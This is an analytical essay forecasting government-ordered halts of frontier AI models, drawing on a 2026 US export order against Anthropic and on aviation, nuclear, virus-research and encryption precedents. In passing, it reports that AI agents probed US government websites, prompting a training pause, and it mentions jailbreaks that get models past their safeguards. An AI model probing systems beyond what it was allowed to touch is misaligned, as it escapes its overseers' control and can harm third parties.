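# Forecasting the first government-forced halt of a frontier AI model: legal form, trigger and politics

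## What counts as a forced halt, and how one is forecast

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A forced halt is the end or suspension of such a model's development, or of access to it, because of a binding government order. The first worldwide halt began on 12 June 2026, when an export-control order from the US Commerce Department led the American company Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers. The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) described this as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

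The first forced halt has been identified, at least under most definitions, but the next one remains uncertain. A single case is little evidence of how often such orders will come, and this one was unusual because a rule about foreigners became a shutdown for everybody. Another government could use a different law, over a different danger, against a company on better terms with its officials. Forecasters soon estimated the chance of another halt before the end of 2026, with figures ranging from 12% to 52%. The estimates vary partly because forecasters disagree about the odds and partly because they are forecasting different events under the same name.

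### Four events under one name

In a national block, an authority makes a company stop offering an AI service in one country, while the model keeps running elsewhere. Most accounts start with Italy's order of 30 March 2023 against OpenAI's ChatGPT.

A worldwide withdrawal happens when a company takes a model away from users everywhere because of one government's binding order, even if the order doesn't require it to go that far. The order of 12 June 2026 required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign staff in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* states that the directive did not order a general public shutdown. Americans lost access too because the order took effect at once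 and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Strictly speaking, no government has ever ordered a frontier model off the market worldwide, but a government's order has had that effect. Asking about the effect seems more useful than asking what was ordered, since users were cut off either way, but the outcome then depends partly on the company's engineering. A company with good identity checks could receive the same letter next year and keep serving Americans throughout.

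An authority issues a statutory withdrawal order under a law written for AI models, and the order names the model to be withdrawn. The *EU AI Act* is such a law. Its Article 93 allows the European Commission to "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The word "request" is misleading, because Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the article as a power to require these steps, and the Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

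As far as public reports show, no authority had issued a statutory withdrawal order against a frontier model by early December 2026. The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical dialogue with providers. These talks are private, so a case could be well advanced without outsiders knowing, though an actual withdrawal from the EU market would be hard to miss.

Last, a development halt stops a company from training a model or from using it in-house. No government is known to have imposed one on a whole frontier model by the same date. Brazil came closest to halting training. On 2 July 2024, its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop processing personal data to train generative AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*. Meta remained free to train on other data. The authority suspended the order on 30 August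 after approving a compliance plan, as Digital Policy Alert recorded.

In 2026, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a developer to stop both developing and operating an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, according to MLex's *China court orders halt to AI agent in landmark unfair competition case* (2026). But the case was a dispute over unfair competition and concerned a product rather than a frontier model.

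The June order could partly count as the first forced halt of in-house use, since it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. A second letter on 26 June exempted them for Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5. It is unclear how much work inside the company stopped. LBC carried a report that Anthropic's spokesperson declined to say whether prominent staff born abroad would lose access.

### Orders, requests and pauses

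Access to a model can be restricted without a government order. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and its announcement said it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. Companies also halt work on their own initiative. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and paused training again that September, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

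These cases can be separated by asking whether the company would break the law by carrying on. It would if it were defying a binding order, but not if it were turning down a request, though it may suffer other consequences. A company that pauses by its own decision has no order or request to defy.

The test is clearer in law than in practice. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given it a green light. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to companies. That may well be right as a matter of law, but OpenAI had already said that a staggered release was not its preferred method. An official had also told Axios that the administration first tried to get Anthropic to pause its release, failed, and then sent the export-control letter.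 After that letter, any company that received a request had to consider what might follow a refusal.

When a company accepts a request, officials no longer need to issue an order. The number of binding orders could therefore stay at one for years while officials gained more and more say over releases. To measure government control, forecasters have to track requests as well as orders. Predicting orders also requires them to estimate how likely companies are to refuse requests.

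### The forecaster's tools

Suppose a medicines agency has followed 100 new drugs through their first year on sale and ordered 8 of them withdrawn. Someone wants to know whether it will order the 101st withdrawn too.

The 100 earlier drugs are the *reference class*, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability. The *base rate* is how often the event happened in that set, here 8%. Choosing the class is harder than calculating the rate. If the new drug is a heart medicine, and the agency withdrew 3 of the 12 earlier heart medicines, the narrower class gives 25%. The narrower class resembles the new case more closely but has far fewer examples, and no formula determines which class to use.

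Sometimes the reference class contains no events, but a withdrawal that hasn't happened in ten years could still happen in the eleventh. Laplace's rule of succession handles this by adding one to the number of events and two to the number of trials, which gives (0 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 8%. With so short a record, most of that figure comes from the rule's starting assumption, so it is better read as a reminder not to forecast zero than as a measurement.

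An *indicator* is an observable fact that should move the forecast by an amount stated beforehand. Say the agency sometimes calls an emergency meeting about a drug. It did so for 6 of the 8 drugs that it later withdrew (75%) and for 23 of the 92 that it left on sale (25%). A meeting is thus three times as common before a withdrawal as otherwise, and that 3 is the *likelihood ratio*. To update, the forecaster writes the base rate as odds and multiplies:

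prior odds × likelihood ratio = new odds

8 : 92 × 3 = 24 : 92

Odds of 24 to 92 are a probability of 24/116, or about 21%. Counting gives the same answer, because the agency held 29 meetings and 6 of the drugs discussed left the market. If a newspaper then reports the meeting, the forecaster should not multiply the odds by 3 again, because the report follows from the meeting and adds almost no new evidence. This kind of double counting is easy in politics, where ten articles may rely on one official.

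The *Brier score* measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 21% scores 0.04 if the drug stays on sale and 0.62 if the agency withdraws it. Over all 100 drugs, a forecaster who always said 0% would average 0.080, one who always gave the base rate 0.074, and one who also used the meetings 0.067. When events are rare, a forecaster who always says 0% scores nearly as well as one with real insight. It takes many cases to tell them apart, and frontier AI has so far had only one worldwide withdrawal.

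A forecast needs *resolution criteria*, the written conditions that decide whether it came true. If the forecast is that the agency will withdraw the drug, the criteria must settle whether it counts if the maker pulls the drug after a worried phone call. They must also settle whether it counts if the agency bans sales only to under-18s, and pharmacies, unable to check ages, stop selling the drug to everyone.

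The same points affect how real forecasting questions about AI models resolve. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (November 2025) covered controls aimed at frontier AI, but only if they applied broadly and not to a single country or entity. The June order went to one company, so even a forecaster who predicted it exactly could not have counted it towards a yes.

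After the order, users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions that other users write, opened several markets on whether it would happen again. *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* counts only legal requirements, not compliance with informal requests. *Will OpenAI delay OR withdraw a model release* counts a delay made at the US government's request. The restricted preview of GPT-5.6 seems to count for the second market but clearly doesn't for the first. The first market stood at 40% and the second at 20%, even though the first was stricter. The first covers two companies and every government, which explains some of the gap, but both markets had so few traders that neither price deserves much weight.

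The market with the broadest wording, Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives*, also had the highest probability, at 52% in mid-June. Any new binding US restriction on another American company's model would count, even one that only barred service to China. An automated trading account bought in with an estimate near 70%, mainly because the criteria were so broad. That may be a sound bet, but it is not really a forecast of another shutdown.

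### Why law, trigger and politics belong in one forecast

To halt a model, an official needs a legal power that plausibly authorizes the order, an event or finding that gives a reason to act, and a political motive to act when doing nothing would be easier. Estimating the probability of each separately and multiplying them is valid only if the three are independent. If they were, and each had a 30% chance of being present in a given year, the chance of all three together would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

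They are not independent. A frightening finding creates motive, and motivated officials set their lawyers to work. Keep the 30% for the finding, but suppose that once it has arrived the chance of a motive is 70%, and that with both in place the chance of finding a usable power is 80%. The result is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 17%, six times the first answer. In symbols, the forecaster wants

P(halt) = P(trigger) × P(motive | trigger) × P(power | trigger and motive)

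where the upright bar means "given". This treats an order as certain once all three are present, which is a simplification, since a company may give way to a request first.

The June order fits the dependent version rather well. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill to bring remote access under export control was still before Congress. Someone listing the government's powers from the existing rules in May 2026 might reasonably have left out power over remote access. The department claimed it in the letter anyway. Forecasts of formal powers can miss such an event. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025), which concerned the deployment of frontier AI before 2028, stood at 10%, and the department stopped a deployment without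 any general veto.

Politics also affects which findings lead to an order. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put the chance of a comparable US order against another developer at 12% by the end of 2026, 20% by mid-2027 and 30% by the end of 2027. Its near-term figure is low largely because it saw Anthropic as a special case. It said the company had refused to patch or pull the models and was already in court with the government, whereas rival companies were cooperating. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. FutureSearch also considers all current language models vulnerable to jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should block. If that is right, a possible trigger nearly always exists, and whether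 the government acts on it depends on its relations with the company.

Anthropic's evidence supports the same conclusion, though the company was not a neutral party. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Those models stayed on sale. Hostility towards Anthropic would explain the difference, but so would evidence that officials did not share, since by Anthropic's account the letter gave no details of the security concern. One case is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

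The law officials use shapes both the order they issue and the danger they put on record. Export-control officials regulate foreign access, and they issued a ban based on nationality. Brazil's data protection authority acted over personal data. A forecaster who starts with the most frightening capability and then looks for a law to match may end up with a combination of capability and law that no agency could use.

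A fair objection to this approach is that each conditional probability is a judgement with almost no record to check it against, and three judgements leave more room for wishful thinking than one. A plain base rate is cruder but harder to fool oneself with. The sensible precaution is to work out both and, if they differ widely, to find which conditional guess caused the gap before believing either.

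## Earlier halts of aircraft, reactors and virus research

Governments had halted other technologies long before one halted an AI model, and three of those halts are well documented: the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner in 2019, the shutdown of Germany's oldest nuclear reactors in 2011, and a US pause on funding for certain virus experiments that began in 2014. These cases can help show how quickly officials move, which laws they use, and how long a halt lasts compared with what officials first expect. They cannot show how often a scare leads to a halt, because that would also require counting the scares after which officials did nothing.

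### The Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019

The 737 MAX is a narrow-body passenger jet that entered service in 2017. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases, an automatic flight-control function called MCAS had pushed the nose down. According to Business Jet Traveler, Boeing's engineers had added MCAS because the new, heavier engines changed how the aircraft stalls, but a faulty sensor reading could make MCAS force the aircraft into a dive.

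In the first days after the second crash, regulators knew that two nearly new aircraft of the same model had crashed within five months, but they did not yet know that MCAS was to blame.

China's regulator acted first, telling Chinese airlines on Monday 11 March to stop flying the aircraft by 6 p.m. local time, according to Reuters' *China suspends commercial operations of Boeing 737-8 planes* (2019). The deadline was about 28 hours after the crash. The regulator said the two accidents had "some degree of similarity" because both aircraft were newly delivered and both crashed during take-off, according to a statement quoted in DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019).

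The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed on Tuesday, about 61 hours after the crash. Its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2019) stated that "it cannot be excluded that similar causes may have contributed to both events". EASA skipped the usual full consultation and called the suspension interim. A companion document, EASA's *Safety Directive* (2019), used a separate article of EU aviation law to stop foreign airlines from flying the MAX into, within or out of the EU.

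The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, held out longer. In its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), sent to other regulators on Monday, the FAA acknowledged that outsiders were comparing the two crashes but wrote that it had no data from which to draw conclusions or take action. It counted 74 of the aircraft in the United States and 387 worldwide. On Tuesday evening, about three hours after the European suspension took effect, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next entry in the FAA's online log of statements (2021) is the grounding, at 3 p.m. on Wednesday.

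The FAA's emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), relied on evidence that had arrived in the meantime. Wreckage showed the aircraft's configuration just after take-off, and refined satellite data tracked its path. Elwell found that together these indicated similarities with the Lion Air crash and the "possibility of a shared cause". This went little further than what EASA had written a day earlier. The agencies seem to have disagreed mainly about the burden of proof. EASA was willing to ground the aircraft because nobody could rule out a common cause, whereas the FAA wanted some positive sign of one.

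The FAA had the legal power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX all along. Under the US aviation statute (49 U.S.C. 46105(c)), an administrator who finds an emergency related to safety in air commerce may issue orders that take effect immediately. The FAA barred US airlines from flying the MAX anywhere, and everyone else from flying it in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but could not take off again. Airlines that disobeyed risked losing their operating certificates, while individuals and small firms faced fines of up to $13,333 per flight. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

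Boeing itself recommended grounding the 737 MAX that Wednesday, while saying it had full confidence in the aircraft, Business Jet Traveler reported. President Donald Trump announced the order in person, and *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes* (Reints, 2019) described this as a reversal of the FAA's initial support for the aircraft. Dozens of countries had already acted. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) called the decision a retreat and noted that the FAA had last grounded a new aircraft type in 2013, when batteries on the Boeing 787 caught fire.

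The Transportation Department's inspector general, who later reviewed emails and interviewed officials, attributed the FAA's delay in grounding the aircraft to its tendency to wait for detailed data. This suggests that the agency was not acting to protect an American manufacturer. Some of its engineers in Seattle had wanted to ground the aircraft at once. According to NBC San Diego, one made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what the agency's guidelines allow, which an official translated into a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days. The engineer never completed the document containing the estimate, and managers never reviewed it.

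Accounts differ on whether senior officials overruled these engineers. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* disputed news reports that they had. It quoted the inspector general's finding that the first flight data, received on 11 March, was too raw to compare with the Lion Air data, and that some early information suggested MCAS might not have been involved.

A 25% chance over 60 days is a little under 0.5% a day. If the engineer was right, the risk of a third crash in the two days between the Chinese order and the American one was about 1%, and probably less because much of the world's fleet had stopped flying. Waiting for better data could look reasonable on any one day, even though the same daily risk would have been intolerable over a year.

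The FAA was the last major regulator to act, although a forecaster who looked only at legal powers and technical knowledge would probably have expected it to move first. Its denial on Tuesday evening was out of date in less than a day. A regulator with clear powers may still follow its peers, and their orders can be better evidence of what it will do than its own statements.

Official statements would have been a worse guide to the length of the grounding. On 11 March 2019, before grounding the aircraft, the FAA expected to require changes to MCAS by April. It lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, 616 days after imposing it.

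Before the Boeing 737 MAX could return to service, the FAA identified seven safety issues behind the two accidents, and Boeing submitted new software that used both flight control computers at once. In August 2020, evaluators finished testing how that software handled failures. Regulators from the United States, Brazil, Canada and Europe tried out the proposed pilot training together, and the FAA's new head, Steve Dickson, took the training and flew the aircraft for two hours, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

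The emergency statute also required the FAA to begin an ordinary proceeding about the danger, which gave the agency a way to end the emergency order. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) lifted the ban at once for aircraft that would receive their first certificates under the corrected design. For the existing American fleet, a permanent rule replaced the ban and required owners to make the corrections before flying again. Foreign aircraft could return to US airspace, though the FAA could still restrict those whose home regulators did not require the same changes or equally safe alternatives. American airlines also needed approval for their revised pilot training. Other countries decided for themselves when to let the aircraft fly.

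### Germany's reactor moratorium, March 2011

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and led to a catastrophic accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Within a week, German authorities had ordered the country's oldest reactors to stop for three months, although no German reactor had been damaged.

The fullest account of that week comes from an inquiry by the parliament of Hesse, the state that supervised the two reactors at Biblis. According to the Hessischer Landtag's *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), the state's nuclear regulators met its geologists on the Saturday to ask whether anything similar could happen at Biblis. They ruled out a tsunami of that strength, took into account earlier work to protect the plant against earthquakes, and saw no need to act. The state's environment minister, Lucia Puttrich, publicly called Biblis safe. The same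 day, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a safety review of every German reactor.

On Monday morning the foreign minister, Guido Westerwelle, used the word "moratorium" in a radio interview. That afternoon he and Merkel announced one at a press conference, although they had not yet settled what it would involve. As first announced, it would suspend for three months the extensions that parliament had recently granted to the reactors' operating lives. That would have closed only Neckarwestheim 1, because the other reactors had enough left of their old electricity allowances to run through the three months. The plan also had a legal problem, because a government cannot ordinarily suspend an act of parliament by announcement.

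While the politicians talked, the federal environment ministry looked for a law it could use. Around midday on Monday a department head, Gerald Hennenhöfer, proposed section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the supervisory authority stop a plant temporarily to deal with a danger from radiation. He did not involve the working group normally responsible, and he gave the minister no alternative in case a state rejected the legal argument. The minister, Norbert Röttgen, accepted the proposal.

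Ministers had quickly dropped the idea of a new law. Röttgen told the Hessischer Landtag inquiry that legislation would have taken too long if the reactors might be unsafe. Ronald Pofalla, who ran Merkel's chancellery, testified that even a fast bill would have taken several weeks, and that the "charm" of an administrative order was that it could take effect immediately.

An order under section 19(3) needed a safety reason, so the government stopped relying on electricity allowances and selected the seven oldest reactors, whose designs dated from the 1970s. Hennenhöfer later defended the choice, saying nobody in the ministry knew what had gone wrong in Japan. An earthquake had started the disaster, and the methods for calculating whether German reactors could withstand one might also have been flawed.

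The argument had some merit, but it was hard to separate from the politics. Germany had seen widespread anti-nuclear protests, and Baden-Württemberg, home to two of the seven reactors, was due to vote on 27 March. Merkel's Christian Democrats had governed the state for almost six decades. The newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* published leaked minutes of a meeting with industrialists. In them, the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, appeared to admit that the elections were putting pressure on politicians and that their decisions were therefore not always rational. He said the minutes had misrepresented him. The Christian Democrats lost the state to a coalition led by the Greens.

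Röttgen said on the Monday that he did not expect the closed reactors to restart, although the review meant to establish whether they were safe had not started.

German states enforce the Atomic Energy Act on behalf of the federal government, so they had to issue the orders. Merkel's government and the leaders of the states concerned agreed on the shutdown on 15 March, and the federal ministry sent out a text about section 19(3) the next day. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Zur Rolle der Bundesregierung bei der vorübergehenden Abschaltung deutscher Alt-Atomkraftwerke* (2015) records a written exchange about this text between Green members of parliament and the government. The Greens described it as a demand that the states shut the reactors and use the reasons supplied. The government insisted it was only help with drafting.

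Hesse issued its order on 18 March, seven days after the accident. The energy company RWE had to shut down Biblis A immediately and could not restart Biblis B, which was already offline for maintenance. Hesse's nuclear experts still saw no technical need for the order.

RWE sued on 1 April. On 27 February 2013 Hesse's higher administrative court ruled that the shutdown had been unlawful on two grounds, each sufficient on its own. The first was that the state had not given RWE a proper hearing. The second was that the state had not met the conditions of section 19(3), had exercised its discretion improperly and had chosen a disproportionate measure. The Federal Administrative Court rejected Hesse's attempt to appeal. Gärditz's *Relevanz von Verfahrensfehlern und Anlagensicherheit* dates that decision to 20 December 2013.

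The result was predictable as early as 2011, when the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute with roots in the anti-nuclear movement, argued that the orders were probably unlawful. Authorities had to assess the reactors comprehensively before concluding that there was a danger, or even grounds to suspect one, and the institute believed they had not done so for any of the seven.

By the time the courts ruled, the reactors had been offline for almost two years. The three-month order ran out in June 2011, and on 6 August an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act closed both Biblis reactors permanently. The power companies could still seek damages. According to the Greens' question, which relied on a television investigation, E.ON, RWE and EnBW were demanding a total of 882 million euros. DW's *EnBW loses damages case over nuclear moratorium* (2016) reported that a court in Bonn dismissed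 EnBW's claim in April 2016 because the company had not immediately sought an injunction against the shutdown.

A government in a hurry may therefore stretch a law and still get the halt it wants. RWE complied with the Biblis order the week it was issued in March 2011, two years before the court ruled on it. Someone forecasting the halt at the time needed to predict RWE's compliance rather than the ruling. This is a reason to set a fairly high probability that ministers who are determined to act will find a usable power.

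Hesse, however, misused an existing power to shut down reactors, Section 19(3). Officials with no such power would have had to stretch a law much further, and a company might have been more willing to defy them.

### The US pause on gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research here means experiments that make viruses more transmissible or dangerous. Scientists do this partly to learn which mutations to look for in nature. The work became notorious in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Both teams had funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Flu researchers agreed to a voluntary pause in January 2012 and ended it about a year later.

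The government's pause came after a series of laboratory accidents in 2014. In June the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, because one of its laboratories had passed on samples without killing the bacteria. On 1 July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. On 11 July the CDC disclosed that another of its laboratories had contaminated a sample of a milder bird flu with H5N1 and sent it to the Department of Agriculture.

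Nobody fell ill, and none of the accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment. They mattered because the case for such experiments depended on good laboratories being able to contain what they made, and the accidents happened at some of the best-funded laboratories in the country. On 14 July a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group urged a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic viruses until someone had properly weighed the risks and benefits. Other virologists replied that the work was valuable and existing safeguards were adequate.

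The White House announced the pause on 17 October 2014, 98 days after the CDC's disclosure. Several factors may explain why this took longer than the aircraft and reactor halts. No one had died, and officials did not expect any particular virus to escape imminently. The public was also far more worried about Ebola that October, so most of the pressure came from a dispute among experts.

Under the pause, federal agencies would release no new money for experiments that they could reasonably expect to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. Studies of naturally occurring strains could continue unless the tests were likely to have the same effect. The White House asked researchers who already had funding, including those with private money, to stop voluntarily.

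Withholding funding was convenient because the government already controlled the money. US law regulated who could possess certain dangerous pathogens, but gave officials no general power to forbid an experiment because of what it might create. Federal agencies paid for much of the work, however, and refusing to fund it required much less proof than banning it. The government did not need a new statute or evidence that any particular laboratory was unsafe.

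A laboratory with private or foreign money could lawfully have carried on, so the pause was not a forced halt if the test is whether continuing would break the law. A researcher whose salary and staff depended on NIH grants would still have found it hard to continue.

The NIH initially identified 18 affected projects. Its director, Francis Collins, later put the number at 21 and said that 10 had received exceptions, five for influenza research and five for MERS. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception if the work was urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause could cover even research aimed at finding treatments. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS easily, for example, so some researchers were adapting the virus to infect mice in order to test treatments in them.

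During the pause the government commissioned a long study of risks and benefits from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and in May 2016 a federal advisory board recommended extra review for a small class of experiments. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after 1,159 days, and the Department of Health and Human Services replaced it with a framework for research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". The NIH would refer proposed projects to a department panel, which would consider whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the likely benefits justified the risks. As with the pause, the government enforced the framework through funding.

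In the new system's first few years, the panel reviewed only three projects, and critics complained that the definition let too much research escape review. After the COVID-19 pandemic, suspicion that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan made the subject far more political than it had been in 2014. The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later.

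On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order called *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended federally funded work of this kind elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days to write the new policy but missed the September 2025 deadline. As with the MAX, a forecaster would have been unwise to rely on the official timetable.

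The 2025 order also strengthened the government's ability to enforce the rules through funding. An institution that broke them could lose access to federal life-science grants for up to five years, which puts its other research at risk as well as the offending project.

A government can therefore stop much research by withholding money, but only where researchers depend on that money. To address this gap, the 2025 order gave officials 180 days to propose ways to govern research that receives no federal funding, including legislation where existing powers fell short. The gap is even wider for AI, because the leading companies pay for most of their own research.

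## United States export controls on encryption software

Export controls can reach companies and researchers that take no government money. During the 1990s the United States used them to slow the spread of encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Those controls are the closest precedent for restricting software by its user's nationality.

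### Encryption on the munitions list

In the early 1990s the State Department kept the US Munitions List, a register of weapons and military equipment that nobody could export without a licence. The list covered all cryptographic systems and software, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997), and it made no exception for a program a student had written at home.

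The government wanted to go on reading foreign communications. The Ninth Circuit's later ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) reproduces a senior State Department official's explanation that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets keep vital information from the United States. The official mentioned foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers. No single event would reveal this danger the way a plane crash or a reactor accident would, because an agency that can't read a message usually can't tell what it has missed.

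### PGP and the Zimmermann investigation

In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. He published it inside the United States, but copies soon spread around the world. In *Zimmermann's Senate testimony*, which argued for looser export rules, Zimmermann (1996) called it the de facto worldwide standard.

The US Customs Service investigated for three years whether Zimmermann had broken the law when PGP left the country. He said he had not put it on the internet, according to the IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* quotes his lawyer telling reporters that he "gave it to friends" and never exported it intentionally. Prosecutors in California closed the case on 11 January 1996 without charging anyone, and gave no reasons. They may have been unable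 to prove who sent the program abroad, or may have doubted that the law would hold up in court.

The investigation could not bring the copies back, but it may have discouraged other people from publishing. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, told a court that he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the export rules.

### The move to the Commerce Department

President Bill Clinton's order of 15 November 1996, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), set the terms for moving nonmilitary encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export rules. Commerce still treated encryption more strictly than other software. It did not exempt publicly available encryption software, as it did other public software, or let exporters argue that foreigners could already get the same thing elsewhere. The order stated that exports could do harm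 even where comparable foreign products existed, and that courts could not examine the question without exposing classified information.

The order also stated that the government controlled encryption software because of its "functional capacity" and not because of any information it conveyed. That wording looks like preparation for a free-speech case, since a federal judge had ruled seven months earlier that source code, the text that programmers write, was speech.

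Commerce published its detailed rules 45 days later. They took effect the same day, and the department invited public comments afterwards. The rules distinguished between products by key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key and is harder to guess. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) allowed companies to export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to *key recovery*, a design that would let officials with legal authority read encrypted messages without the user's knowledge. The bureau would renew each company's permission every six months if the company was meeting agreed milestones. Officials were using their power to refuse licences to influence how companies designed their products.

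The Commerce rules defined "export" unusually broadly. Giving controlled software or technology to a foreign national inside the United States could count, even by word of mouth. Junger worried that he might have to keep foreign students out of his computer law class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. Posting encryption code on a website also counted unless the owner took adequate precautions to stop it from going abroad. Because an ordinary website was open to everybody, the rules also limited what Americans could publish for one another.

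The export controls exempted printed books, so someone could mail a book of encryption code overseas without a licence but needed one to send the same code on a disk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the note explaining this distinction "intriguing if somewhat baffling".

### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short output that is impractical to reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd, and Snuffle showed how to build an encryption system around a hash function. The code filled fewer than four printed pages. It did not include the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything on its own.

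In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish his encryption program, Snuffle. The department classified Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed a licence even for his academic paper about it. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department decided that the paper had not needed a licence.

Bernstein argued that the export rules were a *prior restraint*, a rule that stops people from speaking until an official gives permission. American courts are more suspicious of these than of almost any other limit on speech. He first had to show that source code was speech, and his witnesses explained that cryptographers use it to convey ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. He then challenged the licensing scheme itself. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard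 that barely limited their discretion. They had 90 days to decide, but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal.

The government answered that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can make a computer do something, and that the rules regulated only this function. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein, against the State Department's rules in December 1996 and against Commerce's version in August 1997. On 6 May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld her decision by two votes to one. The majority rejected the idea that "even one drop" of functionality could cancel the constitutional protection of speech.

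The majority also called its holding narrow, since it covered source code and left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. In dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson argued that most people want encryption code in order to use it rather than read it, so exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech. He thought Bernstein might still win a narrower claim about his own work. Judge Myron Bright, who voted with the majority, saw some validity in the dissent and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case. The majority's account fits Bernstein, whose program didn't work, but Nelson's probably fits most exports of encryption better.

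The victory had little immediate effect. The U.S. Department of Commerce told exporters in a statement that the controls "remain in full effect" while the government considered an appeal. Patel's injunction was already on hold. On 30 September the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, and the appeals court sent the case back to Patel that April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

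Bernstein continued his lawsuit because he considered the new rules too burdensome as well. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of them. Patel dismissed the case the next year without deciding whether the rules were constitutional, and told Bernstein that he could return to court if he faced a concrete threat. In the press release *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein (2003) said he would do so if officials started "harassing Internet-security researchers".

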